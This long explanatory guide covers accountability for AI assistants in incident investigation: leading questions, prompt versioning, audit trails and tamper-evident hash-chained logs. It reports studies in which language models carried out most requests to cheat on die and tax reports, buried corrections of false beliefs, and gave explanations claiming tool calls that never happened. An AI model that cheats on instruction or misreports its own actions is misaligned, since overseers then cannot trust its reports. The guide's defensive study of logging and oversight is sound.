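A question can also mislead by assuming there is a fault to find. In *Causely*, Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026) ran four AI assistants on a test shop, with and without a fault. Some reported nonexistent incidents when the system was healthy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, spent 3.8 times as long on a query about the healthy system as on one about a real fault. The size of the problem is uncertain because Causely ran only 72 trials and sells a product meant to fix it. Still, when an alert may be false, "Is anything wrong with checkout?" is a safer question than "What is wrong with checkout?"

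### Why a warning in the system prompt is not enough

Adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model to ignore the user's assumptions may not make it less likely to agree with them. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested an instruction not to let the user's premise influence the answer. It helped some models a little, barely changed others and made some more inclined to agree. The models had to answer contested questions with only yes or no, so the instruction might work better in an investigation with room for evidence. The shop would have to test this.

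A model that spots a false assumption may still bury the correction. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a patient's mistaken belief. In three, the correction took up at most 5% of the text, and the rest helped the patient carry on. An engineer reading at 02:10 could easily miss one sentence of doubt above a page of rollback instructions.

More specific instructions are easier to check. The monitoring lead could require the assistant to:

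- list a cause that the asker suggests as "suggested by the asker", separately from what the searches found;
- run at least one search that could count against the leading cause;
- put any disagreement with the question in the first line of the answer.

A reviewer can see from the tool calls and the answer whether the assistant did these things. Nobody can see whether it "remained objective".

### Instructions that leave room for denial

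So far the engineer has wanted the true cause but asked for it badly. Someone writing a prompt may also want a particular result and prefer not to say so. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied how people instruct a machine when they can gain from cheating.

In the first study, 597 people had to report ten die rolls. They earned one US cent for each spot reported, so reporting a six for every roll paid best. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine do it:

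| How the participant gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person, with no machine | 95% |
| Wrote rules stating what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study of 801 people let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly the same.

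The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability, because someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. This is persuasive, although the dial also presented profit as an ordinary option, which may have made it seem permitted. Deniability also doesn't explain why honesty fell by about 20 points even among people who had to spell out each false report, a drop the researchers had not expected.

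Most assistants take written instructions, so another of the experiments matches them more closely. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. They did not ask for more cheating from machines than from people. Written instructions therefore do not seem to encourage cheating as the dial did. A product setting that runs from "fast" to "thorough", or a goal such as "minimise escalations", looks more like the dial.

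Whether a language model or a person received the instructions made a larger difference. Models carried out about 95% of the requests for full cheating in the die game and about 60% in a similar game about declaring income for tax. People paid to follow the same kinds of instructions carried out only about 25% to 40%. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have all long since been replaced, so current rates may be quite different.

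Suppose the head of operations adds "keep customers confident in our payment partners" to the instructions for outage reports, and the assistant then leaves the gateway out of its summary. The head of operations can truthfully say that nobody told the assistant to hide anything. A human analyst given the same instruction might have asked what it meant, or refused.

Participants in the die-game experiments played for cents, had no colleagues to face and knew the true answer because they had seen the die. An investigator at work usually doesn't know the truth in advance, so a manager who writes a slanted instruction may sincerely believe that it will lead to the right answer. Jobs and reputations can depend on an outage report, which gives people stronger reasons both to cheat and to fear discovery. The shop therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how many of its managers would slant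 a prompt.

The experiments support the rule that an instruction limiting an investigation should state the limit and what the assistant must disclose about it. "Be quick" lets everyone deny having chosen what to skip, whereas whoever wrote "Skip any source that takes longer than 60 seconds, and list it as unread" can be asked to defend that choice. An explicit ban on misreporting, attached to each request, also worked better in the experiments than a general reminder about honesty.

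### The outdated wiki at Amazon

A retrieved document can mislead an assistant even when the question is fair. Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. One stopped shoppers from checking out, using their accounts or seeing product prices for six hours. NDTV reports that a disruption on 2 March showed wrong delivery times at checkout and led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that another outage, on 5 March, led to 6.3 million lost orders.

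Amazon publicly confirmed that one recent incident involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". A wiki is a set of web pages that staff write and edit. The company said that the other incidents involved no AI tools and that AI had written none of the code. It did not say which incident involved the wiki, but the one on 2 March is the most likely match because NDTV reports that Amazon's AI tool Q helped trigger it.

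In the same statement, Amazon called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. This fits the sentence about the wiki only if "cause" means the reason the damage spread, because bad advice from an AI tool contributed to the mistake.

Internal documents described in the press put more weight on AI. According to Ars Technica, a briefing note seen by the Financial Times listed new uses of generative AI, without fully established safeguards, as a contributing factor. Roytburg, citing the same newspaper, adds that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting it was prepared for. Amazon described the meeting as routine.

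The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, which contradicts the headline of the Ars Technica report. NDTV describes a 90-day programme that requires two people to review an engineer's work before any coding change. Both accounts could be right if the rule covers every change, with or without AI.

The wiki page's owner is one of three people who might be accountable for the advice, because the owner could have corrected or deleted the page. But the owner may have written it for colleagues who would notice its age, without knowing that an AI tool would read it. The page may also have had no owner, which is common after an author changes teams.

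The person who configured the tool could not check every page. But anyone who connects a company wiki to an assistant can expect some pages to be out of date, and can have the tool show each page's date or leave out old pages. The engineer who made the change could have checked the advice if the tool named the page it came from. Amazon did not say whether the tool did.

On these facts, the person who configured the assistant has the most to explain about the advice, because one setting could have dealt with every stale page. The page's owner should answer for it only if somebody had assigned them the page and told them the assistant used it. The engineer should answer for acting on the advice without opening its source, if it had one. Since Amazon says its systems let the error spread, whoever was responsible for the safeguards against that should explain too.

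Giving the assistant better evidence may not cancel out a misleading page. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added misleading evidence for a wrong diagnosis to medical cases. The stronger versions of this evidence cut final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points, and the models still leaned towards the wrong diagnosis after all the genuine evidence had arrived. The study did not test old documents, but an outdated guide could plausibly have the same effect, so removing the guide is safer than relying on the logs to outweigh it.

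### Owners, versions and expiry dates

Software teams already keep a history of changes to their code, and they can manage prompts in the same way. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, recommend giving version numbers to prompts, document indexes and tool definitions, and linking every change to a person and a time. They imagine a bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank needs to know which prompt the assistant was using at the time and who approved it, but that information is scattered across configuration files and emails.

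For the shop, the procedure has five parts:

1. **Owner.** The monitoring lead owns the system prompt, and every template and internal guide has its own named owner and a deputy. Anyone can suggest a change, but only the owner can release it.
2. **Version number.** The system prompt and templates share one number, because they act together. The audit trail stores that number with each answer.
3. **Reason.** The owner writes down the problem that prompted the change and the effect expected from it. "Improve quality" is not a reason.
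4. **Tests.** The owner runs the old and new versions on past cases before release.
5. **Expiry.** Each runbook (a written troubleshooting procedure) and internal guide has a date after which its owner must renew or withdraw it.

The test set should include some false alarms and causes other than faulty releases. If most of the past cases are faulty releases, a prompt that leads the assistant to blame the release every time will score well. The owner should ask about each case in three wordings, one neutral, one that includes a wrong guess, and one that presents the same guess as a senior colleague's view. Thirty cases in three wordings, each run three times because answers vary, come to 270 investigations. At three minutes each, that is 13.5 hours of machine time, which the shop can spread over several assistants running at once.

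Some tests should also last for several exchanges. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that models in simulated consultations tended to converge on the misconceptions of biased patients, a weakness that single-question tests miss. The owner should keep a few cases back for the final check, since it is easy to adjust a prompt until it fits the examples at hand.

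An invented record of the change after the outage might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 12, replacing 11 |
| Owner | Monitoring lead |
| Change | Deleted "Check recent releases first." Added a required search for evidence against the leading cause |
| Reason | Version 11 blamed a release for errors that an expired certificate had caused |
| Test with neutral questions | Correct in 66 of 90 runs before, 65 after |
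| Test with a wrong guess in the question | Correct in 41 of 90 runs before, 58 after |
| Cost | Typical investigation rose from three minutes to four |
| Approved by | Head of operations |

The record shows that somebody accepted an extra minute per investigation in return for better answers to leading questions. If that minute makes a later outage worse, the head of operations can explain why the trade-off seemed worthwhile. The owner may need to change a prompt during an outage, with no time to test it. The shop can allow that if the change gets its own version number and expires after a day unless the owner tests it.

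An expiry period of six months may suit a guide to the checkout, while a list of on-call phone numbers might need checking every month. A guide can still become wrong the day after its owner renews it, so the shop's release checklist should also include identifying the guides that describe the changing service and notifying their owners.

A guide can also expire on the night the engineer needs it. The search tool should still return it, with a warning at the top giving its age and owner, but the assistant should not recommend a change to a live system based on an expired guide alone. Ordinary software, not the model, should add this warning, as with the list of unread sources.

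## Keeping an audit trail that can settle a dispute

A version number on a prompt is useful only if people can later find out which version the assistant was using. In the week after the outage, the engineer remembers that the assistant sounded certain, and the monitoring lead remembers that in testing it usually mentioned other causes. Both may be honest, so without a record made at the time, the head of operations can only decide whom to believe.

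An audit trail records who asked, what instructions the assistant received, what it did, what it found, what it answered and who relied on the answer. Most systems already log some of this, but even a large log can lack the detail in dispute, so the organization has to decide what to record before a dispute arises.

### Five things an auditor has to establish

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict that an auditor has to reach. They write it as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action in question, c is its context, ν is the finding that it complied with a policy or violated it, r is whoever was responsible, and σ is the protection against anyone altering the evidence. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record:

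| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the shop's record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The arguments and results of all 14 tool calls |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The retries, refusals and approvals between the question and the rollback |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every detail that the shop's rules depend on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the engineer to the assistant, its tool and the database |
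| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

A log can list every action but omit the details needed to understand them, so Nian and colleagues measure recoverability in two ways. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields preserved for those actions. Suppose each tool call needs five fields: the tool, its arguments, the result, the time and the identity used. A log with only the tool name and time for all 14 calls has 100% coverage and 40% fidelity. It would show that the assistant searched a log at 02:15, but not which log it searched or what it found.

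Lifecycle coverage means recording the steps around an action as well as the action itself. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the assistant changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the record contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell a routine message from an attempt to get around the policy.

The framework works best as a checklist. An organisation must set a minimum standard for each dimension before it can call a system auditable, and the paper gives no guidance on what that standard should be. Its evidence also comes from tools that the researchers built themselves. How much detail the record needs depends partly on what the assistant can do. Bilal and colleagues link audit duties to each level of autonomy, so an assistant that can roll back a release would need a fuller record than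 one that only reads logs.

### How one missing field can make a rule uncheckable

Suppose that after the outage the shop adopts the rule "a rollback needs prior human approval". In a later outage, an engineer rolls back a release at 02:21. To decide whether she followed the rule, an auditor needs to know:

- which release she rolled back, and when;
- who approved a rollback, and whether that was a person or a program;
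- which release the approval covered;
- when the approver gave it.

The log has 10,000 entries, including the rollback at 02:21 and the second on-call engineer's approval of it, but the approval has no timestamp. The engineer followed the rule if he approved the rollback before it happened, but she broke it if he approved it afterward. Nobody can tell which happened from the log, even with another 10,000 entries about memory use and network traffic.

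Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. For a rule π, they call the set of fields it needs F<sub>π</sub>, and the steps whose records could supply those fields S<sub>π</sub>. If any field in F<sub>π</sub> is missing from the record of every step in S<sub>π</sub>, checking the rule gives ⊥, meaning undecidable from the record, instead of "comply" or "violate". The proof takes only a few lines because they define a rule as decidable only if the record contains all the fields it needs, and they concede that the result is not deep.

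It is still useful because the shop can apply it before anything goes wrong. The monitoring lead can list the fields each rule needs and check that the log includes them. This might take an afternoon, but nobody can add missing times to last month's approvals.

The required fields don't strictly have to include a clock time if the software numbers each entry as the event happens, because the auditor can tell from the numbers alone whether the approval came first. A blank field is ambiguous, since it could mean that nobody gave approval or that nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest marking explicitly when each phase begins and ends. The rollback tool could write "approval: none given" when nobody approved, so that a blank always means a logging fault.

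The proposition covers only rules that software can check. No list of fields would let a program decide whether an engineer "properly considered other causes", so a person has to judge that.

### A record of the checkout investigation

An invented record of the night of the outage might begin like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asker | On-call engineer, staff number 0417 |
| Identity used | checkout-assistant, acting for 0417, read only |
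| Question | "Did the release cause this?", 12 November 2026, 02:14:02 |
| Model | Version 3.2 requested, version 3.2 answered; settings saved |
| Instructions | System prompt and templates, version 11; provider's built-in instructions not disclosed |
| Document retrieved | "Checkout errors after a release", last edited March 2024; full text saved |
| Relevant sources not read | Gateway connection log and transaction log, neither connected |
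| Answer shown | "The latest release is the most likely cause. Roll it back." Shown at 02:17:04 without a list of unread sources |
| Relied on by | On-call engineer, who rolled back release 4.18 at 02:19 |
| Her reason | "Errors started after the release" |
| Approval | None given; no rule required it |
| Added later | 13 November, head of operations: the cause was an expired gateway certificate |

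The tool calls follow. The table shortens the results, but the trail keeps them in full.

| Call | Time | Tool and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:06 | Search guides for "checkout errors" | One guide, which recommends a rollback |
| 2 | 02:14:13 | List releases, 01:00 to 02:14 | Release 4.18, live at 01:48 |
| 3 | 02:14:21 | Checkout error rate, 01:00 to 02:14 | 0.3% at 02:05, 4.2% at 02:10 |
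| 4 | 02:14:33 | Read errors in checkout log, 01:00 to 02:14 | Timed out after 20 seconds |
| 5 | 02:14:55 | Retry of call 4, 02:05 to 02:14 only | 1,912 lines, of which the model received 200; mostly "payment not confirmed" |
| 6 | 02:15:08 | Compare releases 4.17 and 4.18 | 38 files changed, three of them in checkout |
| 7 | 02:15:20 | Read the three checkout files | A new check on discount codes |
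| 8 | 02:15:34 | Read errors in order log, 02:05 to 02:14 | 604 lines, mostly "order left unpaid" |
| 9 | 02:15:47 | Read errors in web server log, 02:05 to 02:14 | Nothing unusual |
| 10 | 02:15:58 | Search checkout log for "discount", 02:05 to 02:14 | 11 lines, no errors |
| 11 | 02:16:10 | List release running on each server | 4.18 on all servers |
| 12 | 02:16:23 | Memory use on checkout servers, 01:00 to 02:16 | Normal |
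| 13 | 02:16:35 | Search past incidents for "checkout release" | Two, both fixed by a rollback |
| 14 | 02:16:49 | Checkout error rate, 02:10 to 02:16 | 4.2% |

This record settles the dispute over the assistant's answer, which named only one cause. It also helps reviewers ask better questions, because it shows that the release had been live for 22 minutes before the errors rose, that calls 5 and 8 both returned messages about payments, and that somebody had set the log tool to pass on only 200 lines. A log of only successful calls would have omitted the timeout in call 4, which kept the assistant from reading the checkout errors from before 02:05.

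Longer investigations need more fields in the audit trail. When a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, the software compresses it, and an instruction from the user can be lost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging which identifiers and fixed constraints each compression kept or dropped, with a link to the full transcript and a code for checking that transcript. If one agent passes work to another, the trail should include the task, the permissions passed with it and the result returned.

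### What existing standards would have kept

An engineer who only switches on standard logging gets much less than this. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets standard names for the details of each model and tool call, with separate names for the model requested and the model that answered, which may differ. But the system prompt, the question, the answer, and each tool's arguments and results are all optional, and software should leave them out by default because they can be large and sensitive. A default log of the outage could list the tools used and the timeout, but not the "payment not confirmed" messages.

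The shop can add this text to its ordinary monitoring data, or store it separately and log a reference to it. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, partly because that storage can have its own access rules. This suits the shop because many people can open the monitoring dashboards, but few of them need to read a colleague's questions.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* also points out that the fields identify which version of an agent ran, as a developer would want, but not who authorised it or under what limits. The format may also change. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* describes the conventions as still in development, and according to a notice on OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project has moved them to their own repository. The shop should record which version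 of the conventions its logs follow, so that an investigator can still interpret the fields years later.

The log that Ojewale and colleagues propose covers a much longer period in less detail. It follows a model from its training data through selection, testing and deployment to daily use, with entries such as "DeploymentCompleted" and "ServingConfigChanged". Human decisions have their own entries, each with an owner and a reason. These decisions include approvals, temporary exceptions to a normal control, and formal statements, such as one that testing is complete. This log would show who approved version 11 of the prompt and when it went live.

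For individual questions, it can store short codes or redacted summaries and point to fuller logs elsewhere. Nian and colleagues add that its event types leave out tool calls and retries. The shop therefore needs both kinds of record. If both contain the same deployment number, an investigator can trace the answer at 02:17 to the approval somebody gave weeks earlier.

Financial auditors have a good test of whether a file contains enough. IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit documentation, requires a file that an "experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" could understand. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 230* (2013), an older edition from the British audit regulator, requires the file to record who did the work, who reviewed it, the evidence, and the significant judgements. Auditors must also document how they dealt with information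 that contradicted their conclusion. They can use a spoken explanation to clarify the file but not to replace it.

The shop can run this test by giving the record to an engineer who was asleep that night and asking them to explain the rollback without speaking to anyone. They would easily understand the searches, but not why their colleague discounted the 22-minute delay, because no tool call contains that judgement. Her one-line reason helps a little. The form would have helped more if it had also asked, "What evidence points the other way?"

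The FRC edition allows auditors to leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking, and suggests that a summary with references to the evidence can help a reviewer. Software can easily save all 1,912 log lines, but an outsider still needs a page that explains which ones mattered.

### Who could have changed the record

Even a complete file proves little if the people it might embarrass can edit it. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on four levels:

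- **Level 0, none:** anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Level 1, append-only:** the system accepts new entries, but nobody can delete or reorder the old ones.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** each entry contains a code computed from the entry before it, so a change to one breaks the links that follow.
- **Level 3, signed:** the system also signs entries with a secret key, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the shop's own software.

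A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. In a chain, each entry's hash depends on its own text and on the previous hash:

```
hash of this entry = SHA-256(hash of previous entry + text of this entry)
```

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Suppose that in a later outage the second on-call engineer refuses to approve a rollback and his colleague goes ahead anyway. The hashes below are invented, and much shorter than real ones:

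| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:19, first engineer asks to roll back release 4.21 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:20, second engineer refuses | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | 02:21, first engineer rolls back release 4.21 | b40a | e95d |

The first entry has nothing before it, so it uses a fixed starting value, for which Ojewale and colleagues chose the word "GENESIS".

The next morning, somebody changes "refuses" to "approves". When software recomputes the hash of entry 2, it gets 1f83 instead of b40a and reports a mismatch. If the forger replaces the stored hash with 1f83, entry 3 no longer matches entry 2, because it still contains b40a as the previous hash. The forger then also has to recompute entry 3 and every entry after it.

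Anyone with full control of the database can rewrite the chain so that it passes every check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an access-control system for AI agents, acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the chain with a hash stored elsewhere. The shop could send its latest hash every hour to an outside firm, or to storage that does not allow deletion. If the outside firm has e95d for entry 3 and the shop's chain now has a different hash there, somebody has altered the record.

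A signed log still needs an outside copy, because whoever holds the secret key can sign a false entry. As Nian and colleagues point out, signing protects a log only from the moment it is signed, so signing an old log doesn't help with earlier changes.

### Records that vanish and records of things that never happened

A chain can lose entries without anyone cheating. If a crash destroyed entry 3 in the example, the two remaining entries would still fit together, with no sign of the rollback. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested how often such losses happen in a system that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run. The system saves each decision to a chained record before it answers, and refuses to answer if it cannot save.

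In 70 runs, most of them with an injected fault such as a crash, a frozen database or full storage, a separate program compared 155,946 requests with the record and found that no decision the system had returned was missing. Shaw then switched on a database option that confirms an entry before it has reached the disk. With that option on, crashes destroyed seven decisions over five runs, at least one in each, yet every hash chain still passed its checks. All the measurements come from one product on one laptop, and none of the faults was a power cut. Even so, they show that the shop should ask its supplier about this database setting as well as about hash chains.

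For 287 requests, the faults also left an entry for a decision that never reached the requesting program. An entry that allows a rollback therefore does not prove that the rollback took place, so the tool that performs the rollback has to add its own entry.

The shop must also decide what the assistant should do when it cannot write to the trail. If it stops, the record stays complete, but the engineer may be investigating the same database failure and need the assistant to keep reading logs. The product that Shaw tested can let a call go ahead and save a marker of the gap on its own disk. The shop could allow this for searches and require a working record before the assistant changes anything. While the trail is down, the engineer could still roll back a release by hand.

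Keeping such a record adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program some of them built, which checks each tool call before it runs and creates a signed, chained entry. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. At the median, the 14 calls at the shop would add about an eighth of a second to a three-minute investigation. The system Shaw tested, which waits for the write to disk, answered in a median of 32 milliseconds when nothing was wrong, which would add less than half a second over the same 14 calls.

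The checks that come with the record could cause more trouble than the delay does. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If such errors occur at random, about 16% of investigations with 14 calls would have at least one legitimate search held up. The shop can record every search and filter only changes to live systems.

### Why asking again is not a substitute

If the record has gaps, asking the assistant the same question again may not fill them, because the second answer may well differ. A model usually chooses each word partly at random. Some providers let customers set a seed, the starting point for the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". Since the outage, the provider may also have changed the model, a colleague may have edited the guide, and the log store may have deleted old lines. Small differences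 can grow, because each search depends on the results of the one before.

The shop can remove several of these causes by saving the original tool results and giving them to the same model version. Repeating this ten times helps show whether the original answer was chance. If the assistant blames the release in nine runs, its instructions or the evidence probably led it to that answer, but if it does so only once, the original answer may have been chance. A new run may request a search that the original never made, so there would be no saved result to give it. Even ten matching runs wouldn't prove which searches the assistant ran at 02:14.

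The assistant's own explanation cannot replace the log either. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 found that the reasoning a model writes out can omit information that influenced its answer. An explanation the model generates the next morning might even include the claim that the payment gateway looked healthy, although no tool call reached it.

A log of actions can expose that error. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that creates a signed receipt for every tool call and compares the receipts with the model's claims. The comparison reveals when the model reports five results but the tool returned three, reports a call that never happened, or omits a call. Receipts cannot show why the model stopped at the release. The shop can keep the model's written reasoning as a source of leads if the record labels it as the model's own account and keeps it separate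 from the tool results.

### Privacy, storage and the provider's records

A full trail contains a lot of information about people. At the shop, it includes every clumsy question an engineer typed at two in the morning and how long she took to act on the answer. At a benefits office, it may include claimants' bank statements. Staff who expect their manager to browse their questions may ask fewer of them or turn to a private chatbot. The trail would then miss the investigations for which a record is most important.

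Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers. They recommend storing details such as times and versions rather than full text, and recording who opens the log. This would protect the engineer's privacy, but the shop's dispute depended on the exact words of an answer and the contents of one tool result. The shop would do better to encrypt the full text and let people open it only for a named incident, with approval from two people. It should also forbid managers from using the trail to rank engineers. Such ranking could also bring the assistant under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

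The engineer should be able to read the records of her own investigations. They may help her, as the internal emails and call notes helped the paralegal whom the High Court cleared.

Privacy law may require the shop to delete personal data, even though nobody may alter the chain. *aiAuthZ* reconciles the two requirements by having each entry's hash cover a hash of the sensitive text, not the encrypted text itself. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted text and leaves the rest of the entry in place, so the chain still passes its checks. The system also adds a new entry to record the deletion.

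Keeping only a hash of erased text has two weaknesses. Anyone can recover a phone number from its hash by hashing every possible number until one matches, unless the system mixes in a random secret and deletes the secret too. Once the text is erased, the trail can show that a search happened but not what it found. The system should therefore suspend erasure for any investigation still in dispute.

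The cost of storage is a weaker objection, at least for a business of this size. Suppose each of the 14 tool results averages 50 kilobytes, the instructions, question and guide together take another 50, and the answer takes 10. Each investigation then takes 760 kilobytes. At 200 investigations a day, including those that alerts start automatically, a year's records come to about 55 gigabytes. If storage costs two US cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them costs about $13 a year.

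Careless design can multiply the storage needed. Before each step, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, so a system that saves every input in full stores the first tool result 14 times. One investigation then takes up about 6 megabytes, and a year's records take up almost 440 gigabytes. Saving each piece once, with a list of the pieces in each input, avoids the repetition. The shop will probably spend more on managing access to the trail than on disks.

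Records that only the provider holds, such as its built-in instructions, are the hardest to secure because a small shop may not be able to get them by contract. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a compromise for companies that won't share their logs. The provider issues a signed reference to its own record of the answer, with the model version and a hash of any confidential material. The shop cannot read that material, but if the provider later produces it for a court, the shop can use the hash to check that it has not changed since the night of the outage. This helps only if the provider issues the reference at the time and keeps the record it refers to.

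Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own hardware, and built a program that keeps one. The program added a median delay of under 1.3 milliseconds per action. But it does not protect the log from someone with full control of the computer, which would normally include its owner. In a contract dispute, the provider could reasonably say that the shop had edited its own log. If each side sends the other the latest hash of its log every day, each can prove it if the other later rewrites its record.

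## Checking an answer against its evidence

An audit trail helps the head of operations work out, days later, what the assistant did. The engineer has a more urgent use for the same records at 02:17, when shoppers can't pay and she has to decide whether to act on the assistant's answer.

Rereading the answer won't help much, because a fluent wrong answer looks just like a fluent right one. She, or whoever reviews the answer, has to compare it with the evidence:

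1. Split the answer into claims that can each be true or false.
2. Open the record cited for each claim, and check that it exists, covers the right period and contains what the claim needs.
3. Run one query that the assistant did not run.
4. Ask what would be true if the answer were wrong, and look for it.
5. List the relevant sources that the assistant did not read.

### The five checks on the night of the outage

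The assistant's answer was "The latest release is the most likely cause. Roll it back." Those two sentences state or imply at least four claims. The assistant cited no records, so the engineer has to find the closest tool calls in the audit trail herself:

| Claim | Closest record | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| The release went live before the errors began | Calls 2 and 3 | Release live at 01:48; error rate still 0.3% at 02:05 and 4.2% at 02:10 |
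| The release changed something that could break checkout | Calls 7 and 10 | A new check on discount codes; 11 log lines about discounts, none of them errors |
| No other cause is more likely | Calls 9 and 12 | Nothing unusual in the web server log or memory use; nothing about the payment gateway |
| A rollback will stop the errors | Call 13 | Two earlier outages that ended with a rollback |

Splitting the answer would not have exposed the mistake, but it shows that "most likely" depends on a comparison the assistant barely made. Opening the records would have raised real doubt, because the errors did not start immediately after the release and the log contained none from the discount check.

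A reviewer who opens only the records behind the answer's claims can miss evidence that the answer leaves out. For example, none of the four claims depends on the payment messages from calls 5 and 8, so the reviewer might not read them.

The extra query should give a different result depending on whether the answer is right. If the discount check were blocking payments, most of the unpaid orders should include a discount code. The assistant could read the order log but never counted how many did. Suppose the engineer counts and finds codes on 30 of the 604 unpaid orders, about the usual share. The discount check is then an unlikely cause. This query would have shown that the answer was weak, but it would not have identified the true cause, since the release also changed 35 files outside checkout.

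Next, she asks what she would see if the release were not to blame. Payments would also fail in places the release did not touch. Suppose refunds go through the same gateway but use older code. A small test refund would have exposed the error, because its failure would make the release a poor explanation and the gateway a good one.

*JustDiag!* (2026), a proposed design for diagnostic assistants, would give her a record to start from. The assistant records its evidence, the rival explanations, any remaining contradictions, and whether it had resolved the case or was still uncertain when it stopped.

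She would have found the cause fastest from the list of unread sources, here the gateway's two logs, because it would have sent her to the payments team. If she can log in to a checkout server, she can also open a test connection to the gateway and read the certificate's expiry date without seeing either log. An assistant may leave sources unread even when it has access to them. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that one widely tested assistant often failed to examine all the available files and tended to choose the first anomaly it detected.

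During an outage, the engineer should therefore start with the unread sources, then try the refund, and leave the discount codes until she is waiting for someone to call back. If nobody answers the phone, she may still decide to roll back the release, but she would know she was guessing and could record that as her reason.

### Evidence found but not cited

Opening the cited records is only useful if the assistant cites what it found. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often assistants cite what they found when investigating advanced persistent threats, skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. The researchers screened 6,217 reports of real attacks and reconstructed 56 attacks as simulated logs. The logs contain 16.4 million records, and fewer than seven in every 10,000 belong to an attack.

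The assistant starts with three alerts, two of them false, and isn't told which one is real. It can search the logs but not change them. It must cite records in its report for each thing it says the attacker did. The researchers created seven logging conditions and 370 cases by removing different parts of the logs. The main comparison tests eleven models on ten of the attacks.

The benchmark gives credit for an attack action only if the citations establish it. For example, one record may show that process 4312 created a file, while another shows which program was running as process 4312. An investigator needs both records to identify the program that created the file. With full logs, 70.1% of the actions that the records could establish needed at least two records.

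Wang and colleagues count attack actions at four points. The totals below sum each model's results across all seven conditions, so the same action appears many times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eleven models.

| Symbol | Attack actions counted | All eleven models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | All actions in the attacks | 3,740 | 340 |
| R | Actions that the available logs could establish | 3,058 | 278 |
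| O | Actions for which the searches returned enough records | 1,355 | 210 |
| K | Actions for which the report cited enough records | 764 | 134 |

The share of the attack that a report supports is then a product of three shares:

```
K/N = (R/N) × (O/R) × (K/O)

all eleven models:  0.818 × 0.443 × 0.564 = 0.204
GPT-6 Astra:        0.818 × 0.755 × 0.638 = 0.394
```

The logs could establish some of what the attacker did (R/N), the assistant found enough evidence for part of that (O/R), and it cited enough evidence for part of what it found (K/O). Separating these losses helps with accountability because different people can fix them. If R/N is low, the organisation needs to collect or connect more logs. If O/R is low, the assistant searches badly, and the configurer should look at its instructions or the choice of model. If K/O is low, the evidence is already in the tool results, and the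 configurer can change what the report must include.

On average, the models found enough evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the logs could establish, but cited enough for only 25.0%. That leaves about 19% for which they found enough evidence but did not cite enough. A report may still mention some of these actions.

The average includes some weak models, the lowest of which had a citation coverage of 4.0%. With full logs, GPT-6 Astra acquired enough evidence for 80.3% of the actions, and its citations supported 50.8%. It found enough evidence for far more actions than the average model did, but it also had more actions, about 30 in every 100, for which it found enough evidence but didn't cite enough of it.

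In one of its investigations, GPT-6 Astra made 22 tool calls and retrieved enough evidence for all 13 attack actions, but cited enough for only ten. For one of the other three, the report included a necessary record only in the description of a program, not among the citations for the action. For each of the other two, the report left out the record of a program ending. A reviewer with the audit trail could quickly repair omissions like these.

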